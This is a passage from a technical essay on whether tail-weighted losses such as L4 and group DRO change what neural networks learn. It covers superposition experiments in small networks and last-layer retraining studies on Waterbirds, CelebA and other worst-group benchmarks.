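$$\Delta T_{\text{average}}=\sqrt{R}-1,\qquad \Delta T_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt{R}+1}-1 .$$

For $R=10$, the delay is 2.16 without weights and 0.13 with them. For $R=100$, the delays are 9 and 0.29. The unweighted delay grows without limit as the imbalance increases, whereas the weighted delay never exceeds about 0.41. The formula is for weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, a milder correction than the one in the digit experiment. But both versions of the model end at the same solution.

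If training stops partway through, the two networks can differ in more than their final layer. In the simplified model, the unweighted network may not yet represent the distinction between the rare classes, while the weighted network already does. This is a feature change in the earlier sense, although continued training would remove it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's formulas describe learning on the training data, not accuracy on new data. Their weights are also fixed by class rather than following the current losses, but CVaR or group DRO should have a similar effect early in training, since the examples the network learns last are the ones whose losses stay high.

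### Where tail weighting should matter

The two bodies of theory are compatible because they cover cases that differ in how much error remains on the hardest training examples. In the three-feature autoencoder, some error has to remain, and L4 favors a different arrangement of features from the one squared error might happen to produce. In an overparameterized linear model, no error remains, and the example weights affect only the path training takes. Strong regularization puts a large network in much the same position as a small one by preventing it from fitting every example. Polynomial losses are the main exception, because with them the example weights still influence classifiers that get every training example right.

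The theorems don't settle whether tail weighting changes what a deep network learns when it fits every example. A network that learns its own features could fit them in many different ways, and the weighting might lead it to learn different features early in training and keep them. The linear proof excludes this because training can reach only one zero-error solution, but nothing guarantees the same for a practical deep network. The theory therefore predicts, but doesn't prove, that tail weighting will make a substantial difference to what a network learns when the network can't fit every training example, or when training stops before it does.

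## Small networks trained under different loss exponents

A network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 functions can't get them all exactly right, so the theory predicts that tail weighting should matter here. Researchers have trained networks like this under several loss exponents and worked out how they compute their answers. In the clearest case, replacing squared error with the fourth power of the error changed the algorithm the network learned. That experiment followed from an earlier one in which a network trained on squared error seemed to have found such an algorithm but hadn't.

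### A misleading first model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components that each do one job. The network takes 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of which are zero. For each number $x_i$ it should output $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$, where $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It has 50 neurons, each of which applies ReLU once. A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons to the output, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU part.

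The naive solution gives 50 of the 100 functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower squared error than this and seemed to spread all 100 functions across its neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on the inputs being sparse than computation in superposition should. They called it "compressed computation" and left open whether it was computation in superposition.

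Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to the residual connection. The original network first turns each input into a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space and later reads its outputs along the same directions. Because the directions are random, they are only approximately perpendicular, and a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. The neurons have to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs, so their real target is

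$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_{j} M_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

where the "mixing matrix" $M$ contains the corrections.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained networks directly on this target with different choices of $M$. When a network ignores a function, its squared error on that function averages 1/6 when the input is active, so the naive solution has an average loss of about 0.083 per feature. With $M=0$, networks trained on sparse inputs did no better than this. The loss fell steadily as the standard deviation of $M$'s random entries increased to about 0.03. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 most prominent directions in $M$. The networks had beaten the naive solution by fitting the mixing term, not by computing extra ReLUs.

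This network had responded about equally to all 100 inputs, at around 70 percent of the correct strength, which looks just like superposition. An even response is therefore not enough to show that a network computes more functions than it has neurons. The network must also beat the naive solution on targets that contain no mixing term.

In response to these findings, Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the original paper, commented that squared error may be the wrong loss for eliciting computation in superposition. Such computation does many things at low precision, but squared error rewards getting continuous values close to correct. He suggested more discrete labels, a computation with several steps, or a loss that punishes outlier errors more.

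### Changing only the exponent

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried the last of these suggestions. They removed the residual connection, which sets $M$ to zero, and asked the network for $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ alone. The whole network is

$$\hat{y}=W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where the encoder $W_{\text{in}}$ carries the 100 inputs to the 50 neurons and the decoder $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the neurons' activations into 100 outputs. Each input feature is zero with probability 0.98 and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, so two features are active on average. They trained each network from random weights for 100,000 steps and used 10 random seeds for each exponent.

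Under squared error, the network still found the naive solution, learning half the features almost perfectly and ignoring the rest. Under a fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 features about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of result as 4.

To measure how evenly each network spread its error, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim calculated every feature's mean squared error on inputs where the feature was positive. They divided the standard deviation of these 100 values by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. If half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error, the standard deviation equals the mean and the coefficient is 1. The L2 networks scored 0.999. For exponents above 2, the coefficients were between 0.028 and 0.046.

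Changing the seed moved the coefficient by at most 0.003, and the coefficient's gap between L2 and the other exponents is hundreds of times larger than that. Differences in update size are also unlikely to explain this gap. Gradients under L4 become tiny as the errors shrink, but these runs used Adam, which rescales each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients.

The change just above 2 makes sense because, as in the linear autoencoder, many codes tie under squared error when one positive feature is active at a time, and a higher exponent favors the codes that spread the error evenly. An exponent below 2 should instead favor a few large errors, and therefore dropping features, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't train networks in that range.

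The tie at exponent 2 doesn't explain why the L2 networks dropped half their features so consistently. They could have merged features in pairs, for example, with the same loss on inputs with one active feature. Inputs with several active features, or the way training proceeds from random weights, must have led them to drop features instead.

### How the L4 network computes its answers

The weights of the L4 encoder fall into two well-separated groups. Most are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. Each feature has large positive weights to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, which form its codeword. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords. Two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so most pairs share one neuron or none.

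Suppose feature 7 has the value 0.5 and every other feature is zero. The computation then goes as follows:

1. The encoder sends about 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17 to each neuron in feature 7's codeword and about −0.01 to every other neuron.
2. The ReLU step sets the negative values to zero, so only the neurons in the codeword stay active.
3. The decoder matches this pattern against the codewords and produces its largest output, about 0.4, at position 7.

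If feature 7 is −0.5 instead, its codeword neurons receive −0.17 and stay at zero, while the others receive only about 0.01. All the outputs are close to zero, which is correct for a negative input. The shared neurons therefore compute the ReLU of each feature rather than passing its value along.

The decoder is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder. An encoder that maps 100 features to 50 neurons has no exact inverse, because many different inputs produce the same values at the neurons. The pseudoinverse returns the smallest of those inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the weights of the trained decoder and those of a scaled pseudoinverse, where 1 would mean that they were identical up to scale. Because the codewords overlap little, the decoder reads each feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it.

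Overlap still causes interference. A feature that shares one of its five neurons with an active feature registers weakly even though it is off. The network reduces these false readings by shrinking all of its outputs. With one active feature, the output is about 0.81 times the correct value, and this factor is almost the same for all 100 features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword identifies the feature. They took the activations that feature $i$ produced on its own codeword and placed them on the neurons of feature $j$'s codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the decoder then produced its largest output at position $j$. The choice of active neurons, rather than their exact activation values, therefore determines which feature has the largest output.

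### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested their description of the mechanism by building a new network from it. They recorded which neurons belonged to each feature's codeword and discarded all other information in the roughly 10,000 trained weights. The new network had three adjustable numbers: one encoder weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse decoder. Its L4 loss was about 1.13 times that of the trained network.

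They also replaced the trained codewords with ones they had generated themselves. The table compares these networks with two simple baselines.

| Network | L4 loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Generated codewords, equal use of neurons, minimal overlap | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords, minimal overlap | 1.36 |
| Random codewords as generated | 1.90 |
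| Naive solution | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

Minimal overlap between codewords and roughly equal use of the neurons therefore matter much more than which neurons each codeword contains. Even random codewords with no adjustment come far closer to the trained network than the naive solution does.

These reconstructions are the best evidence that the description is right, although no hand-designed network matched the trained one exactly. Part of the remaining gap arises because the encoder's positive weights are not all equal. Letting each encoder weight vary freely, while keeping the trained codewords and a pseudoinverse decoder, reduces the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times that of the trained network. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller positive weights, which would make sense if the network reduces the weights of its most-used neurons. The number of codewords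 a neuron belongs to accounts for about 67 percent of the variation in these weights. But the best weights vary by a similar amount in a code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't know why.

The decoder also has some structure that the pseudoinverse lacks. Replacing the trained decoder with a pseudoinverse raises the network's loss by 15 percent, while a network trained with a pseudoinverse decoder from the start has a loss only 5 percent higher than the original. Most of the 15 percent therefore comes from the encoder having adapted to its own decoder during training.

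*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed random sparse binary codes as a way for networks to compute more functions than they have neurons. The L4 network learned a similar design. The match isn't exact, because the paper analyzes logical ANDs of pairs of true-or-false inputs, whereas the L4 network computes ReLUs of continuous values.

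### What happens to the average error

The L4 network's errors on active features are much smaller and more even than the L2 network's, but its average squared error isn't necessarily lower. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured each feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive, which leaves out the false readings the feature gives when other features are active.

When an input has a single positive feature of strength 1, each feature produces a fixed list of neuron activations, so the projection argument for the autoencoder applies. Summed over all 100 features, the full squared error can't be lower than 100 − 50 = 50, or 0.5 per input. The naive solution reaches this minimum, with an error of 0 on half the features and 1 on the other half.

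For the L4 network's codewords, the decoder with the lowest squared error would output about 0.5 for the active feature, while the trained network outputs 0.81. The trained decoder is close to the pseudoinverse, which suggests that it is a scaled-up version of the least-squares decoder. If so, the 99 inactive outputs are each off by about 0.08. Their squared errors add up to about 0.66, and the active output adds 0.04, for a total of about 0.7. This is about 40 percent higher than the naive solution's squared error.

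Under the fourth power, a missing output of 1 has a loss of 1, whereas 99 false readings of 0.08 have a combined loss of about 0.004. Real inputs usually contain more than one active feature, which changes the exact figures. L4 training removes the largest errors but results in a higher average squared error, so an evaluator who looked only at that average could easily conclude that the L4 network was a slightly worse version of the L2 network.

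### A change of features and of algorithm

The L2 and L4 networks differ in both the features they represent and the algorithm they use. In the L2 network's naive solution, no neuron responds to the 50 ignored features, so a new decoder couldn't recover them. The L4 network does represent those features. The L2 network uses a separate neuron for each of the 50 features it represents, while the L4 network encodes every feature across several shared neurons and then has to separate the overlapping codewords.

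An outside replication largely supports this. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in this line of work, but Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained their own small networks, with 50 to 400 neurons and two or four times as many features. L2 and L4 networks differed sharply at every size on a measure of how evenly the hidden layer spreads its features. Borobia and colleagues also fitted new linear decoders to the hidden activations, which is a version of last-layer retraining. In all 60 L2 networks with 50 to 200 neurons and twice as many features, neither the original decoder nor the new one could reliably identify which feature was active, even when only one was. In the smallest networks, some features shared a representation, so no readout could distinguish them. In the larger ones, every feature was distinguishable in principle when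 active alone, but some were represented so weakly that no linear readout could always detect them once a second feature was active.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that restoring the original model's random 1,000-dimensional embedding made almost no difference to the codewords, the swap test or the three-number description. In a network ten times as large, with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, the error had a coefficient of variation of 0.06. Reducing the original embedding to 50 dimensions raised the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.20, so the error was less even but still far from the naive pattern. For these last two networks, they checked only how the error was distributed, which isn't enough to establish the mechanism, as the compressed-computation model showed.

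### Other losses that lead to shared neurons

Networks can also learn to share neurons among features without tail weighting. Linda and Phil trained tiny linear autoencoders to compress three, four or five features into two neurons, with one feature active at a time. They ran each setup five times under four losses: squared error, L4, cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy treats the outputs as competing answers, one of which is right, while binary cross-entropy treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question.

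Under squared error, the feature directions followed no consistent pattern, and some lay almost on top of each other, as expected if the codes tie. Training under L4 kept the directions from pointing the same way or opposite ways, because L4 penalizes a false reading of −0.5 as much as one of 0.5. Cross-entropy arguably produced the clearest superposition of the four.

The result for cross-entropy makes sense because this loss depends only on how far the right answer's score is above the others. Any number of features can have separate directions around a circle, and each scores highest along its own direction. The network can then lower the loss towards zero by making all the scores larger. If two features share a direction, the decoder can favor one only at the expense of the other, so they can't both get a probability above one half and some loss always remains. Ordinary cross-entropy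 therefore favors giving every feature its own direction, even without extra weight on the worst examples.

Binary cross-entropy gave a good triangle for three features, but with four or five, the network represented two at right angles and dropped the rest. Linda and Phil suspect that this loss penalizes false positives especially heavily. Geometry also limits how many features the network can represent without error. To answer every yes-or-no question correctly, these networks need a positive score for the active feature and negative scores for all the others. In two dimensions, that requires an arc of more than 180 degrees between each feature's two neighbors. Together, these arcs cover the circle twice, for a total of 720 degrees, so at most three features fit. With four or more, some error has to remain, and in these runs it fell entirely on the dropped features.

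The patterns were much less clear in a further test with five features, two of them active at once. Linda and Phil couldn't use cross-entropy fairly there because it assumes one right answer. These autoencoders only store and retrieve features, with no nonlinear step, so they show that the loss can change a representation but not that it can change how a network computes.

In *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026), Gibson trained a network with one hidden layer to perform a computation. Given a blend of several tokens (items from a large vocabulary), the network had to output equal probabilities for those tokens and almost none for the rest. The loss was KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that the network can't change. The encoder's weights again split into two groups, giving each token a sparse binary codeword, and the decoder read each token from the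 same positions.

The network appears to work like a Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. The hidden layer marks every position that appears in the codeword of at least one input token. Each output then counts how many of the positions in its own token's codeword are marked. For a token in the input, all of them are marked, while other tokens usually have at least one unmarked position. Sometimes the input tokens' combined codewords cover another token's entire codeword, and the network wrongly includes that token in its answer. Gibson's account of the mechanism doesn't fully explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal.

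The two networks have similar codes but very different errors. The L4 network makes small errors on nearly all inputs, and its training limits the largest errors. Gibson's network is almost exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. Sparse binary codewords are therefore not enough to show that a network was trained on a tail-weighted objective or that its worst errors are small.

Even a loss based on squared error can lead to shared neurons on a different task. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the logical AND of every pair of 100 true-or-false inputs, a total of 4,950 functions. The standard setup had 1,000 neurons and three inputs on at a time. Newgas used root mean squared error but weighted rarer cases more heavily, so that pairs with no inputs on, one input on and both inputs on contributed equally. These weights were fixed for each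 type of case and did not depend on the current errors.

Training produced a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron has a weight of about 0.1 from some inputs and −0.25 from the others, in a seemingly random arrangement. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes, which combine like this:

| Inputs on | Both weights positive (A) | Only first positive (B1) | Only second positive (B2) | Both negative (C) | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
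|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise, but the decoder can average it out over the many neurons in each class. The same neurons work for all 4,950 pairs because they fall into different classes for each pair.

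Newgas found this sharing even in networks with enough neurons to give every pair its own, so a shortage of neurons isn't always the reason for it. The learned circuit also differs from the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, in which each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the inputs. The circuit's form depends on the task and architecture as well as the loss, so the L4 result is best understood as a comparison within one task, where raising the exponent above 2 with everything else fixed replaced private neurons with shared ones.

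### From training to fine-tuning

The L4 experiment makes an effect of the objective about as easy to detect as possible. The network has a single hidden layer and no spare capacity. Its features are independent, equally common and equally important, and the experimenters know exactly what they are. In a language model, features differ in frequency and importance and depend on each other, and later layers can correct earlier layers' mistakes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether the same solution appears in deeper networks.

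They also trained every network from scratch, whereas developers who want to reduce rare failures usually start with a model already trained on average loss. Continuing to train a finished L2 network under L4 would be a more relevant experiment for those developers. It would take little compute, but no one appears to have published it.

Bhagat and colleagues ran the closest existing test of whether a new objective can reorganize an existing network. They took a network trained with the mixing term and fine-tuned it on clean targets under squared error, and its loss immediately returned to the naive level. This confirms that the network's advantage depended on the mixing term, but it leaves the question about new objectives open because they changed the targets and not the loss function.

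Fine-tuning could be harder than training from scratch. A network with random weights responds at least slightly to every feature, so training has something to strengthen. In an exact naive solution, the neurons don't respond when an ignored feature is the only one active. On those inputs the error is large, but the gradient for every weight is zero, whatever the exponent. The network could learn about an ignored feature only from inputs in which other features are also active. It would also have to give up 50 private neurons that already work almost perfectly. L4 training might still reach the L4 solution, since a real L2 network won't be exactly naive and most inputs that contain a given feature contain others too. It might equally stop at some intermediate arrangement.

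No published study seems to have trained a compressed-computation network with the other tail-weighted objectives (CVaR, DRO and focal loss). They may not have the same effect as L4. In the four-feature autoencoder, CVaR merges features in pairs, while L4 gives each feature its own codeword, and CVaR could merge features in the compressed-computation network too.

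## Image and text classifiers trained for their worst group

Realistic classifiers have millions of weights, and nobody knows in advance which features they should contain, so researchers can't reverse-engineer them as fully as the small networks. But they can test whether a classifier that does better on its worst group represents new features or just makes better use of features that average-loss training would also have produced. So far the evidence mostly favors the second explanation, but nearly all of it comes from networks that started from pretrained weights, and from tests of what a linear classifier can extract from their activations.

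### Birds and backgrounds

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what makes that answer right. In the Waterbirds dataset, the spurious feature is the background. Each image is a photograph of a bird pasted onto a picture of land or water, and most birds match their surroundings by design. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 percent of these images but wrong on all 240 mismatched birds, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

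Other standard benchmarks have a similar structure. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men, so gender is a useful shortcut. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, and words like "never" are more common in the contradictory pairs. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, which mention religion, race or gender more often than other comments do.

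Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that average-loss classifiers learn to recognize birds even though they do badly on the mismatched ones. They took ResNet-50, a common image network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and trained it on their own version of Waterbirds. It got 73.8 percent of the worst group right. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, its accuracy on the worse of the two bird types was 93.7 percent, close to the 95.5 percent of a network trained only on birds against gray. Another network, trained without any mismatched birds, had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 percent with backgrounds and 94 percent without them.

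These networks could recognize the birds, but the background often outweighed that information. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores for a picture are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network trained on average loss therefore seems to add the two kinds of evidence, like one of the hypothetical bird networks used earlier to explain an algorithm change.

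### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, the test for a readout change described earlier, can check whether these networks only needed to weight their features differently. Kirichenko and colleagues use the following procedure, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the final linear layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Run held-out examples through the frozen network and record the activations that would have gone into the final layer.
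4. Select equal numbers of examples from each group. In Waterbirds, the smallest held-out groups have 133 pictures, so the balanced set has 532.
5. Fit a new linear classifier to the recorded activations, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.
6. Measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

The new layer can change how much each feature counts, but it can't create a feature that the frozen layers don't provide, so the procedure is useful for comparing training objectives. Suppose a group DRO network beats an average-loss network by 20 points, and we fit a new final layer for each on the same balanced data. Most of the gap should remain if group DRO had produced much better features for the task, but it should close if group DRO had only used the features better.

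The last layer needs to be retrained on examples that are new to the network. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) trained a network on 70 percent of the Waterbirds training data. The network correctly classified all 38 waterbirds on land in that portion, but only 8 of the 18 in the rest. It had evidently memorized the rare examples, so their activations poorly predicted how it would represent new ones. Retraining the last layer on examples the network had already seen gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.2 percent, while retraining it on a separate split gave 89.6 percent.

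Retraining can improve worst-group accuracy even without a perfectly balanced set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Neural collapse, their first hypothesis, didn't seem to occur within the usual number of training epochs on any of the four benchmarks above. Retraining helped when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data, but not when the balance was the same. This supports using the method as a test of features, since the gain seems to come from the balance of the data rather than a side effect of restarting the layer.

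Developers can also apply tail weighting to the last layer alone. In automatic feature reweighting, a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues, each held-out example gets a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network trained on average loss assigns to the right answer (a further factor balances the classes). With $\gamma=4$, an example at $p=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one at $p=0.9$. Hill and colleagues say the method succeeds because these weights indirectly rebalance the groups. A tail-weighted objective can thus improve the worst group substantially while leaving every earlier layer unchanged.

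### Group DRO and average loss on six datasets

The most thorough comparison is by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with four objectives: average loss, loss weighted to balance the groups, loss weighted to balance the classes, and group DRO. Besides the four benchmarks above, they used satellite images of 62 types of buildings and land use, grouped by region (FMOW), and chest X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung (CXR-14). The shortcut in the X-rays is a chest drain, which treats the condition. They tuned the training settings for group DRO but mostly used defaults for the other methods, so the comparison should, if anything, favor group DRO.

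On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent for average-loss training and 90.6 percent for group DRO. This gap of nearly 22 points disappeared after last-layer retraining, when accuracy was 91.1 percent for average-loss training and 90 percent for group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the other datasets on which group DRO could be run.

| Dataset | Average loss | Group DRO | Average loss, retrained | Group DRO, retrained |
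|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.0% | 90.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 33.1% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

The X-ray training data have no group labels, so Izmailov and colleagues could only compare average loss with class weights. Retraining the final layer raised the worst-group AUC from 68.8 to 71.6 percent for average loss and from 71.3 to 72.5 percent for class weights. Across all six datasets, no method beat average-loss training by more than 1–2 points once both had new final layers. The standard deviation between seeds was often half a point to a point, so some of these differences may be noise. On the satellite data, retraining improved both networks by about 10 points, partly because the held-out images, like the test images, were more recent than the training images.

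The group DRO figures above come from early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on the worst group in the validation data. Without it, group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 68.5 percent, about the same as average-loss training and roughly what the interpolation theorems predict for a network that fits nearly every training example. Retraining the last layer of these late versions brought accuracy back to 88.2 percent on Waterbirds and raised it from 66.3 to 90.4 percent on CelebA. The networks had kept most of the relevant information about the birds and the hair, and the deterioration was mainly in their final layers. Except on the satellite data, retraining didn't improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their final layers were already close to optimal.

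Nguyen and colleagues varied which layers group DRO could adjust. They first trained a network to minimize average loss on 70 percent of the data, then applied group DRO with the remaining 30 percent, either to the whole network or only to its last layer.

| Dataset | Group DRO on the last layer | Group DRO on the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| CelebA | 90.4% | 78.3% |
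| MultiNLI | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Letting group DRO change the earlier layers never helped here and often hurt. A whole network can easily memorize the 18 waterbirds on land in the smaller portion, while a single linear layer has less freedom to. The result shows that large gains on the worst group are possible without any change to the features, but it doesn't show that group DRO leaves the earlier layers unchanged when it can train them.

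### When rebalancing makes features worse

Nguyen and colleagues also trained the earlier layers in three ways on Waterbirds and then gave each network a new last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2 percent with average-loss features, 88.8 percent with reweighted features and 88.6 percent with group DRO features. The differences are small and come from one dataset, but the extra weight on rare groups didn't improve the features.

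Research on long-tailed recognition had already suggested this. In that problem, whole classes are rare. A wildlife dataset might have thousands of photographs of deer and a dozen of lynx. The usual remedy was to show the network rare classes more often or give them more weight. Kang and colleagues (2019) instead trained the features and balanced the classifier separately, trying different methods for each. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ordinary training gave the best features, which achieved the best results then known on three long-tailed image datasets when combined with a simple rescaling of the final layer's weights.

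One plausible reason that rebalancing makes features worse is that features depend on the variety of examples they are learned from, and heavy weights on a few rare examples reduce the influence of all the others. Two other findings fit this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues observed that networks with higher average accuracy tended to have better features for the worst group. Izmailov and colleagues compared dozens of architectures and pretraining methods and found the same pattern on every dataset except the X-rays. In their experiments, the choice of pretrained network also affected the features far more than the training objective did.

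### Retraining on biased data

A balanced final layer can hide differences between two networks by compensating for a spurious feature that is still very prominent. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) therefore ran the test in reverse. They trained a network on CelebA with group DRO, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to the original unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 86.3 percent with the network's own final layer but 40.7 percent with the new one, almost the same as the 40.0 percent for average-loss training. If group DRO had made hair color much more prominent in the representation, or gender much less so, the new layer should have done better. A separate probe still identified gender from the frozen activations with 92.5 percent accuracy.

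Deng and colleagues also tried a penalty that, for each hair color, pulls the average representation of men towards that of women. Group DRO with this penalty kept a worst-group accuracy of 64.1 percent under the biased final layer, and the gender probe's accuracy fell to 72.2 percent. The test can therefore detect this kind of change in the representation, which makes the null result for ordinary group DRO more convincing. As Deng and colleagues point out, the test doesn't show whether the original group DRO classifier used gender, because a classifier can ignore information that a probe can extract.

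### How much was left to learn?

The main weakness of the Waterbirds evidence is that the pretrained network could already recognize birds. Izmailov and colleagues kept ResNet-50's ImageNet weights, fitted only a final layer to the balanced set, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2 percent. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds before fitting that layer raised the accuracy only to 92.9 percent. For a larger network with more pretraining, the figures were 94 and 94.3 percent. An objective can hardly change which features a network learns if the network has them before training starts, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

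MultiNLI is a better test. The model was BERT, which had been pretrained on books and Wikipedia. With only a new final layer trained on the task, its worst-group accuracy was 37.4 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers. With a new final layer trained after average-loss training, it was about 73 percent. Average-loss training had therefore made much more information available to a linear classifier, and group DRO still ended up less than a point ahead. Pretraining may have supplied much of that information in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use, so average-loss training didn't necessarily learn the features from scratch.

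Experiments with random initial weights are much rarer. Those by Izmailov and colleagues used only average-loss training. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on average loss, using images made of two halves. The top half showed an easy-to-learn handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half something harder, such as a car or a truck. When the two halves agreed in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, a new linear classifier could identify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When they always agreed, the original networks got every example in the worst group wrong. A linear classifier could still identify the bottom half fairly well if it showed digits or clothes, but not if it showed cars and trucks.

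So average-loss training can fail to learn a feature if a much easier one always gives the same answer. Group DRO can't help in that case because there are no mismatched examples to emphasize. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) removed the mismatched groups from Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments and found that group DRO did no better than average loss. They trained only linear classifiers on frozen representations, but the lack of examples to reweight would affect a full network too. Group DRO seems most likely to change the learned features when the useful feature is hard to learn, mismatched examples are rare but present, and the network starts from random weights. No published study seems to have compared the features from group DRO and average-loss training under those conditions.

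### What last-layer retraining can miss

Two networks can do equally well after last-layer retraining even if they use different features or combine them differently before the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues didn't compare the representations directly or check them against the variation between training reruns. Their results make a large improvement in the features unlikely, but don't establish that only the readout changed. Repeating the additivity test on a group DRO network would be easy, and a departure from simple addition would be evidence of a new algorithm, but that experiment doesn't appear to have been published either.

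Last-layer retraining also can't separate two features that a single neuron mixes. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to photographs of skin lesions, where colored patches appear next to many benign lesions but no malignant ones. Retraining improved accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64 to 86 percent and set 96 percent of the last layer's weights to zero. Some of the neurons it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, so a classifier that relies on them still uses the patch. Le and colleagues showed only a few example neurons, using heat maps that they admit may be inaccurate, and they didn't examine any group DRO networks.

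Useful information may also disappear before it reaches the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) lets the new classifier select features from every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0 to 88.6 percent on CelebA and from 67.3 to 69.7 percent on another set of skin images, although the second gain is about as large as the variation between seeds. On Waterbirds it fell from 92.8 to 90.9 percent. Most of the selected features still came from late layers. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) relearns the step before the last layer, which combines features from different parts of the image. This consistently beat last-layer retraining, with and without pretraining. Networks trained on average loss may therefore contain more usable information than the standard test detects.

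Training the whole network sometimes achieves far more than retraining the last layer. When shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies by shape 21 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34 percent by retraining the last layer on images with their normal textures removed. Training the whole network on those images raises it to 81 percent, so the new data did more than reweight existing features. This comparison changes the images and not the objective, so it isn't evidence about tail weighting, but it does show that last-layer retraining can fall far short of full training when the earlier layers matter.

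Last-layer retraining is also hard to interpret on very small datasets. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried to correct networks that already relied on a spurious feature. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with 8 in each of the smallest groups. Group DRO and last-layer retraining generally did worse than methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. The validation data also had too few rare examples to choose training settings reliably. A balanced set with so few examples per group is too small to fit a new final layer well, so a poor result after retraining wouldn't mean that the network lacked the relevant features.

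### CVaR and focal loss

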